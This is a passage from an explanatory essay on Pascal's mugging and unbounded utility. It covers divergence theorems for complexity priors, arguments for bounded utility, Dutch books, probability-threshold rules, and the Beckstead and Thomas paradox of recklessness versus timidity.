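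The strict version has the same problem. If the utility of each string x is K(x), the expected utility under a complexity prior is the sum of K(x) × 2^-K(x) over all strings, which diverges. To prove this, Tadaki first assumes that the sum is finite and chooses a number d at least as large.

Dividing every term by d gives the weights

r(x) = K(x) × 2^-K(x)/d,

which add up to at most 1. A program can approximate r(x) from below by finding shorter and shorter programs for x, because K × 2^-K never falls as K gets smaller. The universal prior has a special relationship to all weights of this kind: there is some constant c such that r(x) is at most c × 2^-K(x) for every x. Cancelling 2^-K(x) from both sides leaves K(x) ≤ c × d. But complexity has no upper limit, so the assumption must be wrong.

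Slower growth doesn't help, because Tadaki's theorem also applies if K(x) is replaced by a computable function of K(x) that increases without limit, subject to a mild condition on how fast it grows. Even the logarithm of complexity, rounded down, has an infinite expected value. Komponisto's rule sets only a maximum, so expected utility may still converge for some unbounded utility functions that obey it, but obeying it doesn't guarantee convergence.

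De Blanc remarks that expected utility is finite when utility equals complexity. This holds for his example prior, which gives program i a weight of 2^-i before rescaling. If the policy is computable, anything program i produces has a complexity of at most 2 log2 i + C, where C includes the length of the policy. Before rescaling, expected utility is therefore at most the sum of 2^-i × (2 log2 i + C), which is about C + 1.5. Rescaling divides this by a fixed number, so the bound stays finite.

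More generally, for a computable prior over strings, expected complexity differs from the prior's Shannon entropy by at most a constant. Shannon entropy is the average value of −log2 p and measures how widely a prior spreads its probability. The remark therefore holds for any computable prior with finite entropy. It fails if the entropy is infinite, as it is for a prior that gives string n a weight proportional to 1/(n × (log n)²) for n ≥ 2.

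It also fails for the standard complexity prior. Tadaki's strings are finite and de Blanc's perception sequences are infinite, but an environment can output a coded version of any finite string and then repeat one symbol forever. This changes the complexity by at most a constant, so the expected utility still diverges. Since complexity is never negative, every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity.

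### A fixed upper bound

A fixed limit on utility avoids this problem, and jsteinhardt argued that people already have one. He asked whether there is anything so bad that one would pay five dollars to avoid a 10^-100 chance of it. If the answer is always no, then for every outcome X,

10^-100 × (harm of X) < harm of losing five dollars.

So no outcome can be more than 10^100 times as bad as losing five dollars. The same argument applied to gains limits how good an outcome can be.

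komponisto asked why anyone should accept the premise. Some outcomes might be bad enough to justify paying at those odds, but he thought their prior probabilities would be below 10^-100, and that a stranger's words wouldn't raise them that far. jsteinhardt then imagined an outcome with a prior of 10^-1000 and a utility of 10^750. The product is 10^-250, so it satisfies the looser version of komponisto's rule. But if evidence raises the probability to 10^-500, the product becomes 10^250.

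komponisto was willing to pay in that case, because a stranger who could raise the probability by a factor of 10^500 would have earned the money. jsteinhardt replied that this takes only 1,661 bits of evidence, and that the universe might supply most of it. komponisto pointed out that another 1,661 bits would bring the claim to about even odds. He wasn't sure whether his own values included anything worth 10^750 units, but he didn't think a counterintuitive result was enough to prove that they didn't.

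The disagreement is clearer if the probability comes from coin flips. A run of 332 heads has a probability of about 10^-100. Someone who would never pay five dollars to prevent a disaster that happens only after such a run, however bad it was, has bounded utility, while someone who would pay if it were bad enough may have unbounded utility. komponisto can still doubt that anyone has connected a coin to something that bad, but that doubt is about the world and doesn't show how much he would care.

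The size of the limit also matters. In the earlier cube of 2^400 cell-steps, a flip located by a 60-bit rule could change utility by almost 2^400 units. A limit of 10^100 units reduces that change to about 2^332, but multiplying by the flip's probability of about 2^-60 still gives about 2^272. With that limit, a hypothesis has to take more than 332 bits to be too improbable to outweigh one unit of utility. A limit that guarantees a finite total can therefore still let short, far-fetched hypotheses determine a decision.

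### A series of bets that always loses

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post from October 2025, supports bounded utility with a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. He showed that someone with unbounded utility can be offered an infinite series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss (a Dutch book).

A fair coin is enough to show how it works. Someone tosses it until it first comes up tails, and the bets depend on when this happens:

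| Bet | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if toss 1 is heads | 3 if toss 1 is tails |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 12 if it is on toss 2 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 32 if it is on toss 3 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 80 if it is on toss 4 |

Each bet has an expected gain of 1 unit, but the person always ends up losing exactly 1 unit overall. If the first tails comes on toss 1, they win 3 on the first bet and lose 4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, they lose 1 on the first bet, win 12 on the second and lose 12 on the third. Whenever they win a bet, the loss on the next one cancels the win.

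An agent who stops after 100 bets has an expected gain of 100 units. All of it comes from a 2^-100 chance of winning about 1.3 × 10^32 units, and in every other case the agent loses 1 unit. If utility is bounded, the series of bets has to stop, because nobody can offer the larger prizes.

The post acknowledges that nobody has time to make infinitely many bets, but McGee thought it would still be surprising if rational behaviour depended on making only finitely many choices. A commenter compared his argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − ..., which comes to plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians accept that some sums don't converge, rather than deciding that there is a largest whole number.

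The post also uses introspection to argue that utility has a limit. Its author imagines improving a utopia and finds that each change helps less as the world approaches an ideal. By contrast, someone who cared only about the number of paperclips could always find another improvement of the same size. A commenter suspects that the author's impression might reflect how people get used to pleasure, and thinks that utility might have no limit, particularly for suffering.

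### What a bound costs

Another commenter asked where the limit would be. A limit low enough to affect ordinary choices looks like indifference to scale, while one that can only be written with up-arrows makes no practical difference. The author put the limit well above, but not wildly above, what humanity could hope for in a future with friendly superintelligent AI.

To see what indifference to scale means, suppose that W good lives are worth

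W × M/(W + M),

where M is the limit. The value is close to W while W is small compared with M, and it approaches M as W grows. Saving 10M people is worth about 0.91M. A 90% chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 people is worth just under 0.90M, so this utility function prefers to save 10M people for certain.

A commenter on the October post mentioned two objections from philosophical work by Petra Kosonen and Hayden Wilkinson. Kosonen's objection is that bounded utility can conflict with ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Suppose there are 10M people, and the utility function above applies to their total welfare. In one option, each person gets 1 unit of welfare for certain. In the other, a single coin toss decides whether everyone gets 2.2 units or nothing. The coin toss gives each person an expected 1.1 units, but its expected utility is only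 0.48M, compared with 0.91M for the certain option.

Wilkinson's objection concerns the past. If W includes everyone who has ever lived, the value of helping people today depends on how many good lives there have been. An additional life is worth about 1 unit if there were no earlier lives, but only about a quarter of a unit if earlier lives total M. Someone deciding how much to risk for future people might therefore have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which is why philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. The commenter thought the objection might matter less when people can see that further gains are getting smaller.

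### Ignoring small probabilities

The same commenter suggested leaving utility unbounded for guaranteed gains and ignoring tiny probabilities instead. Saving a billion lives for certain could then be worth 1,000 times as much as saving a million, but a small enough chance of saving a billion would be worth nothing. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a rule of this kind, which treats small probabilities as zero before calculating expected utility. He called it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714 for a game in which rarer results pay ever larger prizes.

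*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, another forum post from October 2025, says people have argued much more about how to respond to the stranger than about which probabilities are too small to matter. Its first option is to have no threshold and always multiply probability by utility, so that there are no Pascal's muggings, "only bad bets". Another is to ignore only infinite stakes, which doesn't help with a finite number such as 3↑↑↑↑3. A commenter on the post reverses the original story by having a stranger claim some free apples in a park as his own and threaten to kill 3↑↑↑3 people if anyone takes one. The apples are worth five dollars, so a rule for ignoring threats should presumably treat giving them up the same as paying him five dollars.

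The threshold for ignoring a probability can't be very high. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks, and that they shouldn't dismiss a risk of that size as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold based on a person's lifetime. Someone can ignore a probability if they will face so few gambles at that probability that they expect none to pay off. The post acknowledges that this threshold is still somewhat arbitrary.

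A sharp threshold also makes a tiny change in risk matter too much. Someone who lives for 30,000 days would ignore a disaster that happens once every 30,001 days on average, because they expect fewer than one in their lifetime. But if it happened once every 29,999 days and was bad enough, they would spend their whole life trying to prevent it.

Scott Alexander's inverse lottery, described in the comments on *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, shows how someone could exploit a person who ignores probabilities below a threshold. The lottery has ten million tickets. Each one comes with a dollar, but whoever holds the winning ticket has to pay fifteen million dollars. A person who ignores one-in-ten-million chances sees each ticket as a free dollar. If they take all ten million tickets one at a time, they gain ten million dollars but are certain to lose fifteen million.

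Considering all the tickets together avoids this loss, but then the decision depends on how one groups the risks. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal’s Mugging* similarly objects that if a threshold lies between the probabilities of a broad and a narrow description of a risk, the choice of description determines whether one ignores it. One can divide even a likely event into improbable versions. Every exact sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability far below a threshold of 10^-20, although one of them is certain to happen.

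Ignoring small probabilities is especially awkward for a complexity prior, which gives probabilities to exact programs. A threshold of 10^-20 excludes every hypothesis that takes more than 66 bits, which probably includes the stranger's story and any accurate description of our world. If we apply the threshold only after updating on the evidence, a description of our world may stay above it, but an exact description of the world's future can still fall below.

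One way to avoid this is to rank each act's possible outcomes by utility and ignore the very best and very worst, up to a total probability of 10^-20 at each end. Dividing an outcome into more detailed versions with the same utility then changes nothing. But the remaining outcomes can still be enormously good or bad if short programs lead to them. The weight of Tromp's 51-bit program, for example, is well above the threshold. The stranger's threat is excluded because the rest of his story is long, not because the number is large.

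### Five thousand good trades

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas published a paradox in 2023 that applies to both bounded utility and probability thresholds. Suppose someone can save 1,000 people for certain, or trade that for a 99% chance of saving a billion times as many. Each further trade multiplies the number of people by another billion and the chance of saving them by 0.99. Each trade looks clearly worthwhile, but after 5,000 trades, the number of people is 1 followed by 45,003 zeros and the chance of saving them is only about 1.5 × 10^-22.

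A person who accepts every trade gives up a certain rescue for an almost impossible one. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends this, and timid if it recommends rejecting one of the trades, which means turning down an enormously larger gain because its chance is slightly lower. The only other possibility is to prefer each new gamble to the one before but not prefer the last gamble to the first. That violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

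Maximising expected utility is reckless here if every life counts equally without limit. Bounded utility is timid, because once utility is close enough to its limit, multiplying the number of lives by a billion adds too little utility to make up for the lower probability. Ignoring probabilities below 10^-20 is timid at the 4,583rd trade, which takes the probability from just above that threshold to just below it. That trade can turn a gamble worth more than anything else the person could do into one worth nothing.

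The leverage penalty doesn't settle which of these is right when the probabilities are given. It makes the later trades hard to believe, because each one would let the same person decide the fate of a billion times as many people.
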